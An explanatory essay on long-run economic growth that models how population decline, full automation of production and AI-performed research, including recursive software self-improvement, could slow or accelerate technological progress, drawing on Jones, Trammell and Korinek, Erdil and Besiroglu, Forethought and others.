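The 0.3 percent figure is much less certain than the direction of change. A β of 1.5 would double it, and if Fort and colleagues are right, removing whatever holds firms back could raise growth for a while. Even then, growth that depends on rising schooling and a rising share of researchers can't continue at the same rate indefinitely. If productivity rises by constant amounts, as Philippon argues, its percentage growth rate will also fall. A slowdown is therefore the most reasonable forecast if people continue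 to do the research and nothing else changes.

If research effort grew more slowly, technology growth would probably decline gradually. Suppose the growth of research effort dropped at once from 4 percent to 1 percent a year, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Technology growth would start at 1.25 percent a year and still be 1.03 percent after ten years. It would take about 30 years to fall halfway to its new long-run rate of 0.3 percent.

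## Population decline and other changes that do not depend on AI

The forecast of 0.3 percent growth assumes that the number of researchers keeps rising by 1 percent a year, but that number may start to fall. According to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026), two thirds of people now live in countries where women have fewer than two children on average. The population of such a country eventually shrinks unless immigrants make up the difference.

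### How soon the world could start to shrink

World population is still rising because the large generations born a few decades ago are now having children and people are living longer. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) projects growth from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent ten years earlier.

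Other projections show an earlier population peak, including one in *Health forecasting* by IHME, a health research institute in Seattle, and the UN's own scenario for low birth rates. Wood Mackenzie takes the UN scenario seriously in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), partly because China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN's central projection implied.

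| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, central | 10.3 billion | 2084 | 10.2 billion |
| IHME | 9.7 billion | 2064 | 8.8 billion |
| UN, low birth rates | 8.9 billion | 2053 | 7.0 billion |

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect something close to the last row. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports their August 2026 estimate that women worldwide were having at most 2.19 children on average, just below the 2.20 that would keep the world's population constant. The UN's figure for 2026 is 2.23, and the economists concede that measurement error could account for the difference. Better evidence for their view is that the UN cut its projection of the world's population in 2100 from 11.2 billion to 10.2 billion between 2015 and 2024. Very low fertility has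 also spread well beyond rich countries, with rates of 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia.

Fernández-Villaverde also objects to the UN's assumption that birth rates will partly recover in countries such as South Korea, according to AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*. Past experience supports the objection. Geruso and Spears found 24 countries where women born in some year averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. No later generation in any of those countries got back to 2.1, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026). Even when Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable, women had children earlier but did not have more over their lives. All this evidence comes from a few recent generations, though, so it is a weak basis for predicting how many children people will want in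 2150.

If fertility recovers, the timing will greatly affect the eventual size of the world population. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Long-term population projections* that the population would settle at about 8 billion if fertility started returning to replacement level in 2125, but at 2 to 4 billion if it started in 2175. If fertility instead settled at 1.2 children per woman, roughly the East Asian average today, there would be fewer than a billion people by about 2340.

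### A ceiling on technology

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what a shrinking population would do to the supply of ideas. Suppose research effort falls at a rate η, so that after t years it is S₀e^(−ηt), where S₀ is today's effort. A fall of 1 percent a year is roughly what fertility of 1.55 would eventually produce, with 30 years between generations. The idea production function becomes

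(dA/dt)/A = α S₀^λ e^(−ληt) A^(−β).

Multiplying both sides by A^β and integrating from today to year t gives

(A^β − A₀^β)/β = α S₀^λ (1 − e^(−ληt))/(λη).

Today's growth rate of technology is g = α S₀^λ A₀^(−β). Dividing by A₀^β therefore leads to

A/A₀ = [1 + (βg/(λη))(1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β).

As t increases, e^(−ληt) approaches zero and technology approaches a ceiling of (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β) times today's level. If g and η are both 1 percent, λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, the ceiling is 4.2^(1/2.4), or about 1.8. In Jones's model income per person rises in proportion to technology, so it would never exceed about 1.8 times today's level. Growth of 2 percent a year would raise income by that much in 30 years.

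In this model, people keep inventing things forever, but each year's contribution shrinks so fast that their sum is finite. This happens even if ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), in which case the ceiling is e^(g/(λη)), or about 3.8, times today's level. There is no ceiling if the population stays constant.

Jones estimates that technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the ceiling. Those figures fit a population shrinking by 0.5 percent a year, although Jones presents them alongside results for 1 percent. At 1 percent, Jones's formula gives 49 to 73 years.

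The table shows how slowly the paths separate, with g again at 1 percent, λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4.

| Change in research effort per year | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) | Growth rate by then | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 percent | 1.88 | 0.46 percent | none |
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.29 percent | none |
| −0.5 percent | 1.58 | 0.23 percent | 2.3 |
| −1 percent | 1.51 | 0.18 percent | 1.8 |
| −2 percent | 1.40 | 0.10 percent | 1.5 |

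After a century, people in the world with a growing population are only about 25 percent richer than people in the world whose population shrinks by 1 percent a year. Most of the slowdown in that first century happens because ideas get harder to find, which is true in every row of the table. Population decline has a growth effect because it lowers the long-run growth rate to zero, but nobody would experience it as a sharp break.

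In another version of the model, parents choose how many children to have but ignore how the ideas those children might produce would benefit others. They therefore have fewer children than would be best for society, which a subsidy could correct. But if society waits too long, even the best policy eventually lets the population dwindle, because knowledge is by then so plentiful relative to people that a few more ideas hardly justify raising more children. In Jones's calibration, it is too late once technology growth has slowed to 0.1 percent a year. With the numbers in the table and a population decline of 0.5 percent a year, that would take about 210 years, so this isn't a reason for haste.

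### Ways around the ceiling

The number of researchers doesn't have to fall with the population. Only one or two people in a thousand do research, and a tenfold rise in that share would be enough to keep the number of researchers constant for 230 years while the population fell by 1 percent a year. But with a constant number of researchers, growth would still get slower and slower.

A smaller population may also need fewer new ideas to keep its standard of living. It puts less pressure on land and minerals, and everything already invented remains available, so in Jones's model living standards level off without falling. This outcome is much milder than the paper's title suggests, at least for the people alive at the time. But getting richer still takes as much research as before. A cure for a disease is as hard to find for one billion people as for ten billion, and there are fewer patients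 to pay for it.

A shrinking population also won't keep getting richer indefinitely by inheriting more machines per person. That would require the population to shrink faster than machines wear out, and Jones estimates that population declines by perhaps 1 percent a year or less, while machines wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more. The model could also be too optimistic. If people lost a constant share of their knowledge every year, a shrinking population would eventually get poorer.

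The most serious empirical challenge comes from *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), which found that places with lower birth rates grew faster. Across countries, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 went with about 26 percent more output per worker in 2020. Total output was no lower, even though there were fewer people of working age, according to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026). Wages in 722 local areas of the United States followed a similar pattern. The researchers think firms respond to a shortage of young workers by developing machines to do their work, and countries with lower birth rates did have more patents for labour-saving technology.

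This is good evidence that a country can prosper with fewer births, but it doesn't refute Jones. Ideas cross borders, so a country with few children can still use other countries' inventions. If low fertility everywhere slowed the global flow of ideas, all countries would be worse off, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Acemoglu and colleagues also used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer young people from that of having fewer people overall, and traced their results to having fewer young people. In a population that shrinks at a steady rate, the share of young people eventually stops falling, so the gain may well be a level effect rather than a lasting increase in growth.

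### Untapped talent

Several changes could raise growth by increasing research effort. If effort becomes k times as large as it would otherwise have been, and both paths of effort then grow at the same steady rate, technology ends up k^(λ/β) times as advanced as it would have been. The examples below use the same λ and β as before, and the first three are invented.

| Change | Research effort | Technology in the long run |
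|---|---|---|
| Careers last 50 years instead of 40 | 1.25 times | 7 percent higher |
| Researchers stop losing a third of their time to paperwork | 1.5 times | 14 percent higher |
| Researchers become twice as productive | 2 times | 24 percent higher |
| The world has three times as many researchers | 3 times | 41 percent higher |
| The world has seven times as many researchers | 7 times | 84 percent higher |

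The last two rows show what Charles Jones suggests might happen as China, India and other countries develop. China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. Jones estimates that annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher if half the benefit of this development arrived within a century.

Rich countries waste talent too. Women made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12 percent in 2016, according to Jean-Felix Brouillette. He estimates that removing the barriers women face could raise American growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century. Other occupations have already opened up to more people. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 but 60 percent in 2010. Jones attributes 40 percent of the growth in American output per person over that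 half-century to better use of talent, including the entry of more people into paid work.

These gains are large, but they are level effects and would probably prolong the old trend rather than change it. Research effort must grow 4 percent a year to keep technology growing at 1.25 percent, and a sevenfold increase would be enough for 49 years of that growth. If all the new researchers started work at once, technology would briefly grow more than four times as fast, but countries take decades to build schools, universities and laboratories.

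By then there may be fewer people to recruit. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024). India's prospects are better for now because about 650 million Indians are under 25, as *The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere* points out.

### Better research and abler researchers

Governments could also get more out of the researchers they have by funding them better or wasting less of their time. Society seems to invest too little in research. Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues used differences in tax credits between American states to estimate that R&D earns society a return of around 50 percent, including the benefits to people other than the investor. There is much less evidence on how much discovery would speed up if governments changed the way science works rather than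 spending more on it.

In the idea production function, a reform that makes every research team more effective raises α. Doubling α would leave technology 33 percent more advanced in the long run. Doubling the number of researchers would produce a smaller gain, because more researchers duplicate more of each other's work, while better methods don't add to duplication. Raising α is still a level effect. To have a growth effect, reform would have to lower β, the rate at which progress gets harder, perhaps by making it easier to find and combine what others have already discovered. Halving β would double long-run growth, but if research effort grew by only 1 percent a year, growth would rise from 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

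Longer careers are another one-off gain, even if medicine eventually stops people dying of old age. Jones mentions that zero mortality could let the population grow despite low fertility, but that growth would level off unless people who live longer also have more children. If every woman still had 1.5 children over an endless life, each generation would be three quarters the size of the one before, and the total population would never exceed four times the size of the first generation.

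Some people propose raising human ability, for example by selecting embryos or editing genes. A single improvement would have only a level effect. Ability that kept rising would have a growth effect, but the length of human generations would limit it. Suppose generations were 30 years apart and each was twice as productive at research as the last. With a constant number of researchers, research effort would grow by 2.3 percent a year and technology by only 0.7 percent. To sustain technology growth of 1.25 percent a year, each generation would have to be more than three times as productive as the last.

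A sharp break would need stronger feedback, in which more able people were also better at raising the next generation's ability further. In Jones's equations, ability grows faster than exponentially if existing ability raises the gains from further effort more than proportionally. But Jones considers weaker feedback more natural, under which ability levels off. Even with strong feedback, children would need two decades or more before they could contribute.

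### Much cheaper energy

Fusion or very cheap solar power would raise output directly by cutting costs. Suppose energy takes up 6 percent of spending and its price falls by 90 percent. If people kept using the same amount, they would save 5.4 percent of their income. If they found so many new uses that energy still took up 6 percent of spending, output would rise by about 15 percent, since 10^0.06 is 1.15. Spread over 30 years, that would add about half a percentage point to annual growth.

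This is a level effect, because the price can't keep falling by 90 percent forever. The calculation leaves out extra investment and any inventions that only cheap energy makes possible, so the true gain could be larger. But achieving it would require replacing power stations, vehicles and factories, so a sudden jump is unlikely.

### Collapse and chosen limits

War or catastrophe could end the trend much more abruptly than anything above. Destroying factories would mainly reduce the level of output, not its long-run growth rate, since people who still know how to build them can do so again. Losing researchers would do more lasting damage. If half the world's researchers died and their number then grew at the old rate, technology would at first advance about 40 percent more slowly and would end up about 20 percent behind where it would have been. In the worst case, humanity would never recover.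 Spears and Geruso (2023) warn in *With a Whimper* that a small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive, so centuries of gradual decline could make sudden extinction more likely.

Governments could also stop growth on purpose. Some ecological economists want rich countries to stop expanding output to protect the environment. Moving from a five-day to a four-day week would cut working hours by 20 percent once, and incomes could then keep rising. A cap on total output would stop aggregate growth for as long as governments enforced it. But if the population shrank by 1 percent a year and technology improved enough to keep output at the cap with fewer workers, income per person would rise by about 1 percent a year.

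## What happens if machines can replace labour in production

A shrinking population limits growth only as long as production needs people. If machines could do all the work, a country could enlarge its workforce by building more of them. Output could then keep growing even without higher birth rates or new inventions. Its growth rate would depend mainly on how long machines took to produce enough to pay for their own replacements.

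### Why more machines are not enough today

Some inputs to production are accumulable, meaning that people can increase them by reinvesting output. In modern economies, these include machines and buildings but hardly any labour. *Transformative AI*, Korinek's (2026) lecture for the Bank of England, divides economic history by which inputs are accumulable. Before industrialisation, extra food supported extra workers, and land was the bottleneck. In industrial economies, people can build more capital, and labour is the bottleneck. If AI and robots could do people's jobs, both capital and labour would be accumulable. That would restore the feedback loop in Kremer's model, except that extra output would lead to more machines instead of more people.

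Suppose an economy's workforce and technology stay fixed. It saves a quarter of its output, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and its yearly output is worth a third of its capital stock, roughly the American ratio. In the first year, saving adds 8.3 percent to capital and wear removes 5 percent, so capital grows by 3.3 percent. Output grows by only about a third of that, 1.1 percent, because there are no extra workers to use the extra machines.

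By the time capital has doubled, output is only 26 percent higher. Each unit of capital now produces 0.21 units of output a year instead of 0.33, and capital is growing by just 0.25 percent a year. Growth stops once saving is just enough to replace the capital that wears out. Output then stays 29 percent above its starting level, which is a level effect.

### The growth formula for an automated economy

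Now suppose machines can do every job, and let K stand for all capital, including the robots and computers that do the work. Twice as much capital now produces twice as much output:

Y = BK,

where B is the yearly output of one unit of capital. If people save a share s of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year, capital grows by sBK − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

growth = sB − δ.

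The formula no longer contains K, so growth doesn't slow as machines accumulate. With s at 0.25 and δ at 0.05, growth is 3.3 percent a year if B is 1/3 and 32.5 percent if B is 1.5. Machines take three years to produce their own value in the first case and eight months in the second. Growth becomes explosive, meaning above 30 percent a year, once B passes 1.4.

Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth. An economy run by slow machines might grow no faster than the world economy does today, although it could sustain that rate without more people or better technology.

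If technology also improved, growth would be superexponential. If B started at 1/3 and rose by 2 percent a year, growth would begin at 3.3 percent and pass 30 percent after about 72 years, even if machines did none of the research.

### Trammell and Korinek's result

The most thorough review of these models, by Trammell and Korinek (revised in 2025), reaches the bolder conclusion that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automating research. In their simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of what each produces. Human output stays about the same while machine output compounds, so eventually almost all output comes from machines and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

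The result depends on four assumptions. The most important is that capital can replace labour easily enough. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. By most estimates it is now below one, which means extra machines are of little use without extra workers. If AI pushed it above one, machines could drive growth by themselves, even if they weren't perfect substitutes for people.

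People must also keep saving. Higher returns could make them save more, or they could feel so rich that they save less. Trammell and Korinek show that lower saving can't cancel out the acceleration from improving technology unless people become much less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

For full automation to raise growth sharply, natural resources must not limit output too much. Land, minerals and energy account for less than 5 percent of income. If that share stayed at 5 percent, full automation would raise capital's share from a third to 95 percent. In this version of the model, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by one minus capital's share. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, long-run growth would be 1.5 percent a year at today's capital share and 20 percent after full automation.

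Finally, B must not be very low. The review gives reasons for all four assumptions but no estimate of B, so the evidence for "dramatically" has to come from elsewhere.

### What an artificial worker would cost

One way to estimate B is to ask what it would cost to add an artificial worker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review they updated in 2024, use a model in which investors can buy either ordinary capital or AI workers. Technology stays constant. They find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

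c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. To estimate c, they compare the price of computing with a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does, 10^15 operations a second. This gives about $15,000, which would make growth explosive if people saved about 20 percent of output.

That threshold ignores wear. It implies that B equals 0.3 × (150,000/c)^0.7. The table uses this value of B in the growth formula, again with 5 percent wear.

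| Cost of an AI worker | B | Growth if people save 25 percent | Saving needed for 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 32.5 percent | 23 percent of output |
| $30,000 | 0.93 | 18 percent | 38 percent |
| $50,000 | 0.65 | 11 percent | 54 percent |
| $100,000 | 0.40 | 5 percent | 88 percent |
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 2.5 percent | impossible |

In the Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu says growth could be explosive even if an AI worker cost around $100,000 a year, provided people invested enough. According to the table, they would have to invest 88 percent of everything the economy produced.

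The $15,000 estimate is very uncertain. If matching a person took ten times as much computing, the cost would be $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at current prices. But they expect computing to keep getting cheaper, with its price halving about every 2.5 years. Their estimate leaves out the robots needed for physical work.

How fast capital wears out also matters, because chips don't last as long as buildings. If 30 percent of all capital wore out each year, a B of 1.5 and a saving rate of 25 percent would give growth of only 7.5 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that getting back to explosive growth would take a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

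A more basic doubt is how far workers can substitute for buildings and equipment. In this model, the same factory produces five times as much with ten times as many workers. That may be possible in a half-empty workshop but is hard to believe of a steel mill or a power station. If each factory can use only so many workers, there would soon be too few factories for all the cheap AI labour, and B would depend on how quickly the economy could build more.

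Firms might replace people long before machines were cheap enough to cause explosive growth. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for American labour and capital, a machine that could fully replace a typical worker would earn the same return as other investments if it cost about $1 million and lasted as long as they do. Mass replacement of workers would therefore not prove that explosive growth was about to follow.

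### How quickly machines could pay for themselves

Several researchers have estimated how long individual machines would take to earn back their cost. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman starts with the H100, an AI chip that cost around $30,000 and that he thinks has about the computing power of a brain. A skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns that much in 300 hours. For solar panels, he compares the energy they produce with the energy needed to make them. The best panels produce that much energy in less than a year, and some do so in about eight months in sunny places.

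Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot could pay for itself in about five months by working day and night. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) assumes that mass production would cut the price to $30,000. At that price, a robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

| Machine or industry | Time to produce its own value |
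|---|---|
| AI chip with human-level software | 300 hours |
| Humanoid robot, $30,000 | 6 weeks |
| Humanoid robot, $100,000 | 5 months |
| Solar panel, counting energy only | 8 to 12 months |
| All equipment and buildings in American manufacturing | 2 years |

The last row comes from Forethought's other calculation. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. This row is the most useful for estimating economic growth, because the others value a machine's work at present wages and prices. The first robot might well save its owner $30 an hour, but the billionth would compete with all the others, so its work would be worth much less. It would also need a factory to work in, steel to work on and electricity.

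Expanding quickly raises costs as well. The chip maker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. It normally spreads their cost over many years of chip production. A company trying to double its output every year would have to recover the cost much sooner. The same applies to the energy payback of solar panels, because the usual figures spread the energy used to build a factory over all the panels it will ever make.

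Shulman thinks chips are so cheap relative to skilled wages that buyers could pay much more for them. He also expects better technology to eventually cut the payback time for energy to about a month. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours, so very fast copying is physically possible. But bacteria don't have to build power stations, and their speed is weak evidence of how soon people could design industries that copy themselves so quickly.

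### How quickly a whole economy could copy itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion* deals with these problems by including the whole supply chain. It uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It adds data on the equipment each industry needs, how fast that equipment wears out, and the robots and computers that would replace its workers. It then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if people reinvested everything and technology stayed the same.

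With plants operating as they do now, the economy would double every 1.2 years. If they ran around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, it would double in about 11 months. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen the 1.2 years only to 2.1, because robots and chips are a small part of the total and most of the time goes into reproducing buildings, machinery and metals.

Doubling every 1.2 years with everything reinvested corresponds to a B of about 0.6. This is higher than today's 1/3 because the economy would switch from consumer goods and services to construction and heavy industry. It is much lower than the 1.5 implied by a $15,000 AI worker, mainly because firms in the tables can't make up for missing factories by adding more workers.

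At a B of 0.6, growth depends heavily on saving. If people kept saving a quarter of output, the formula gives growth of about 10 percent a year, several times the present rate. They would have to save more than half of output to reach 30 percent, the threshold for explosive growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also covers a case with costlier mining and energy, construction delays and a plausible amount of consumption. Growth is then about 26 percent a year at current operating hours and 38 percent with plants running around the clock.

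In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) predicts that people would save much more than they do now. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because they would have nobody to staff extra factories, and automation would remove that constraint. Countries and companies would also fear falling behind rivals that reinvested more. Much higher saving is plausible for governments in an arms race, but less certain for households that could suddenly afford much more.

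These calculations describe the rate an economy would settle into. If suitable AI arrived tomorrow, there would be few robots and few machines for making them. Binder finds that total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two.

Binder also measures physical output without converting it into GDP. As machines made steel, trucks and other machines ever more cheaply, the prices of these goods would fall and statisticians would give them less weight in gross world product. Physical output could therefore double every year or two while measured gross world product grew more slowly, especially if people spent their extra income on things that remained scarce.

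The estimates are also not fully independent. Binder uses the same kind of tables as *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison between factories and their output. Together, the estimates make a good case that a fully automated economy could grow several times as fast as today's, even with present technology. The case for growth of more than 30 percent is weaker, because that would also require very high saving, longer operating hours or better machines.

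### How far automation has come

All these estimates assume that machines can already do the work. Earlier machines did part of it, and growth stayed near 2 percent. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy takes this as evidence that further automation need not speed up growth. Besiroglu replies that earlier technologies such as electricity and computers could not fully substitute for labour, so people still couldn't enlarge the workforce by investing. Both agree that growth would be explosive only if automation became much faster than in the past or eventually covered everything.

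AI has recently become much better at work that people do on computers. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects at first. By August 2026, according to Binder, AI had largely taken over writing code for researchers at the leading AI companies, and had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics.

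Even so, Binder thinks current systems are not close to doing all the work that people do, and has tried without success to automate a research job. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely, which excludes tasks such as laying bricks, repairing pipes and loading lorries. Besiroglu recalls estimates that about 30 percent of American work can be done remotely.

Robots are also improving, though the known examples are narrower. Binder reports that language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. Robots trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder gives no success rates, so these examples don't show whether such robots are reliable enough for a factory.

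Binder argues that robots mainly lack good control, since their bodies are already capable enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robotic arms. If Binder is right, progress in AI should carry over to physical work fairly quickly. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, so price may not be the main obstacle either.

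None of this has yet appeared in economy-wide figures. Trammell and Korinek report that up to 2025 growth wasn't rising, machines were still poor substitutes for labour overall, and the supply chains for robots and computers showed little sign of a take-off. Their theory predicts slow growth until machines can do most jobs, so these figures are weak evidence about what would happen afterwards. They do show how far the world still was from an economy that copies itself. According to Forethought, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and people still did much of the work of building them.

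## What happens if machines can do research

If machines could do every job in production but not research, people would still have to do the inventing, so technology would improve no faster than before. If machines could also do research, the number of human researchers would no longer limit growth. Growth would rise to a higher rate and stay there if people kept buying more computers to run the machine researchers, but it could keep speeding up if better technology itself supplied more of them.

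### Faster growth without a runaway

In the idea production function, g = α S^λ A^(−β), an AI system that does a researcher's work adds to research effort S just as another person would. The steady growth rate of technology is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology would grow by about 8 percent a year if effort grew by 25 percent a year, compared with 1.25 percent if effort grew by 4 percent.

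Technology growth would take about nine years to rise from 1.25 to 4 percent, and about 20 to reach 7 percent. It would then level off at about 8 percent, as ideas got harder to find.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect effort to grow far faster than this. Each year, developers train AI systems with about 4.5 times as much computing power, and their methods become about three times as efficient in using it. The computing power available for running the systems grows 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying these trends, they estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. In the decade after AI matches the combined research ability of humans, effort grows fivefold a year in their conservative case and 25-fold in their aggressive case. They conclude that a century of technological progress would probably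 take less than ten years.

The idea production function supports this conclusion if the growth rates are right. With the same λ and β as before, fitting a century of ordinary progress into a decade would require research effort to grow 2.2-fold a year, or almost 3,000-fold in total. Fivefold growth a year would produce about 280 years' worth of progress in that decade, so the estimate has a wide margin for error even though ideas get harder to find.

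The growth rates are more doubtful, because MacAskill and Moorhouse count a better-trained system as equivalent to more researchers and assume that λ stays the same while research effort grows thousands of times larger. They expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

### When software supplies its own researchers

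The runaway case starts with a fixed stock of computers, C. Let A now measure the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then C × A, and the idea production function becomes

g = α (CA)^λ A^(−β) = α C^λ A^(λ−β).

Ord derives the same equation. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. Each doubling also makes the next improvement harder to find, which divides the speed by 2^β. Growth accelerates without any new computers or people if λ/β is above one, and slows if it is below one. AI researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and the acceleration an intelligence explosion.

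When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For the American economy that is 1.25/4, or 0.31, far below one. So even if every improvement in the economy's technology led to a proportional increase in researchers, growth would slow down.

Software has improved much faster relative to the effort that went into it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of running AI rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives a ratio of 1.07. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates for computer chess, computer vision and language models. The table shows what these ratios would imply if λ were 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency took eight months.

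| Technology | λ/β | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.31 | 3.1 times | 95 years | 29,000 years |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.11 times | 4.2 years | 11 years |
| AI, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.97 times | 3.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.90 times | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.78 times | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |

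A ratio just below one would still allow several years of fast progress, and a ratio just above one might produce little acceleration before software reached its limits. Those limits may be far off. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does, so the efficiency of software could double about 17 times before it even matched the brain's.

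The speed of an explosion would also depend on how much automation accelerated research at the start. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) accounts for this initial jump, later returns and the distance to the limits. It estimates a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into one year.

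All these figures depend on how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to train an AI system of given ability, and studies' estimates range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10 a year. If research effort tripled each year, λ/β could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. Counting researchers also leaves out the computers they use for experiments, which have multiplied quickly too. The historical record therefore makes a software explosion plausible but isn't enough to show that λ/β is above one.

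### Adding chips and factories

AI could also design better chips, and robots could build more of them. Both would increase the number of AIs doing research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the odds that progress would accelerate once AI did all the relevant work.

| Feedback loop | Estimated ratio | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above |
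|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Chip design | about 4 | 65 percent | 75 percent |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80 percent | 90 percent |

Acceleration is more likely when feedback loops combine, because their ratios add up. If software had a ratio of 0.6 and chip design 0.5, neither would accelerate alone, but their combined ratio would be 1.1, which is above the threshold of one. Every improvement in either field would supply more researchers to both.

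Chip design gets only 65 percent despite its high ratio because present chip technology may be close to physical limits. The production loop is more secure because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, even without new ideas. These estimates are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and they leave out regulation and other human decisions. They also aren't independent, because all three loops would be weaker if greater intelligence helped research very little.

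### A network of research fields

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others. Better software helps AI design chips, for example, and better chips then run more AI software researchers. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and people spend part of the increase on more computers and research. Growth accelerates if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

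In the model, a matrix lists how much a 1 percent improvement in each technology or stock of capital speeds up additions to every other one. Growth accelerates only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one, which means that a suitable mix of improvements is larger after one pass through the network than it was at the start.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find a surprisingly low threshold for explosive growth. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent would be enough, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper.

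A simplified calculation shows why. If AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the number of AI workers grows at a rate x while the number of people stays constant, research effort grows at fx. Each technology then grows at fx times its own λ/β. This example uses a ratio of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.31 for the rest of the economy.

Better software then adds fx to the growth of AI workers, because the same chips can run more of them, and better chips add 5fx. AI workers and better technology also raise output, which pays for more chips. If labour earns two thirds of income, that adds about 1.5fx. Growth sustains itself when these contributions add up to x:

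7.5fx = x, so f = 1/7.5, or about 13 percent.

The close match with the published figure is partly luck. In the full model, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final production, a larger difference than in this calculation. But the calculation shows how much the result depends on chips. If their ratio were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 29 percent.

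This feedback also explains why growth rises so sharply near the threshold. With 8 percent of tasks automated, each round of feedback is about 60 percent as large as the previous one, so the rounds add up to 2.5 times the first. In the full model, automating 8 percent of tasks is enough to double long-run growth. If that share rises by another five percentage points, the economy reaches the threshold, where the rounds stop shrinking.

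The paper's best-known result is a simulation in which output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere. In the simplified calculation, software then contributes 1 and everything else 0.3, for a total of 1.3. If the software ratio were only 0.6, the total would be 0.9 and growth wouldn't accelerate. The six-year result therefore depends heavily on the software ratio, which researchers have found hard to measure.

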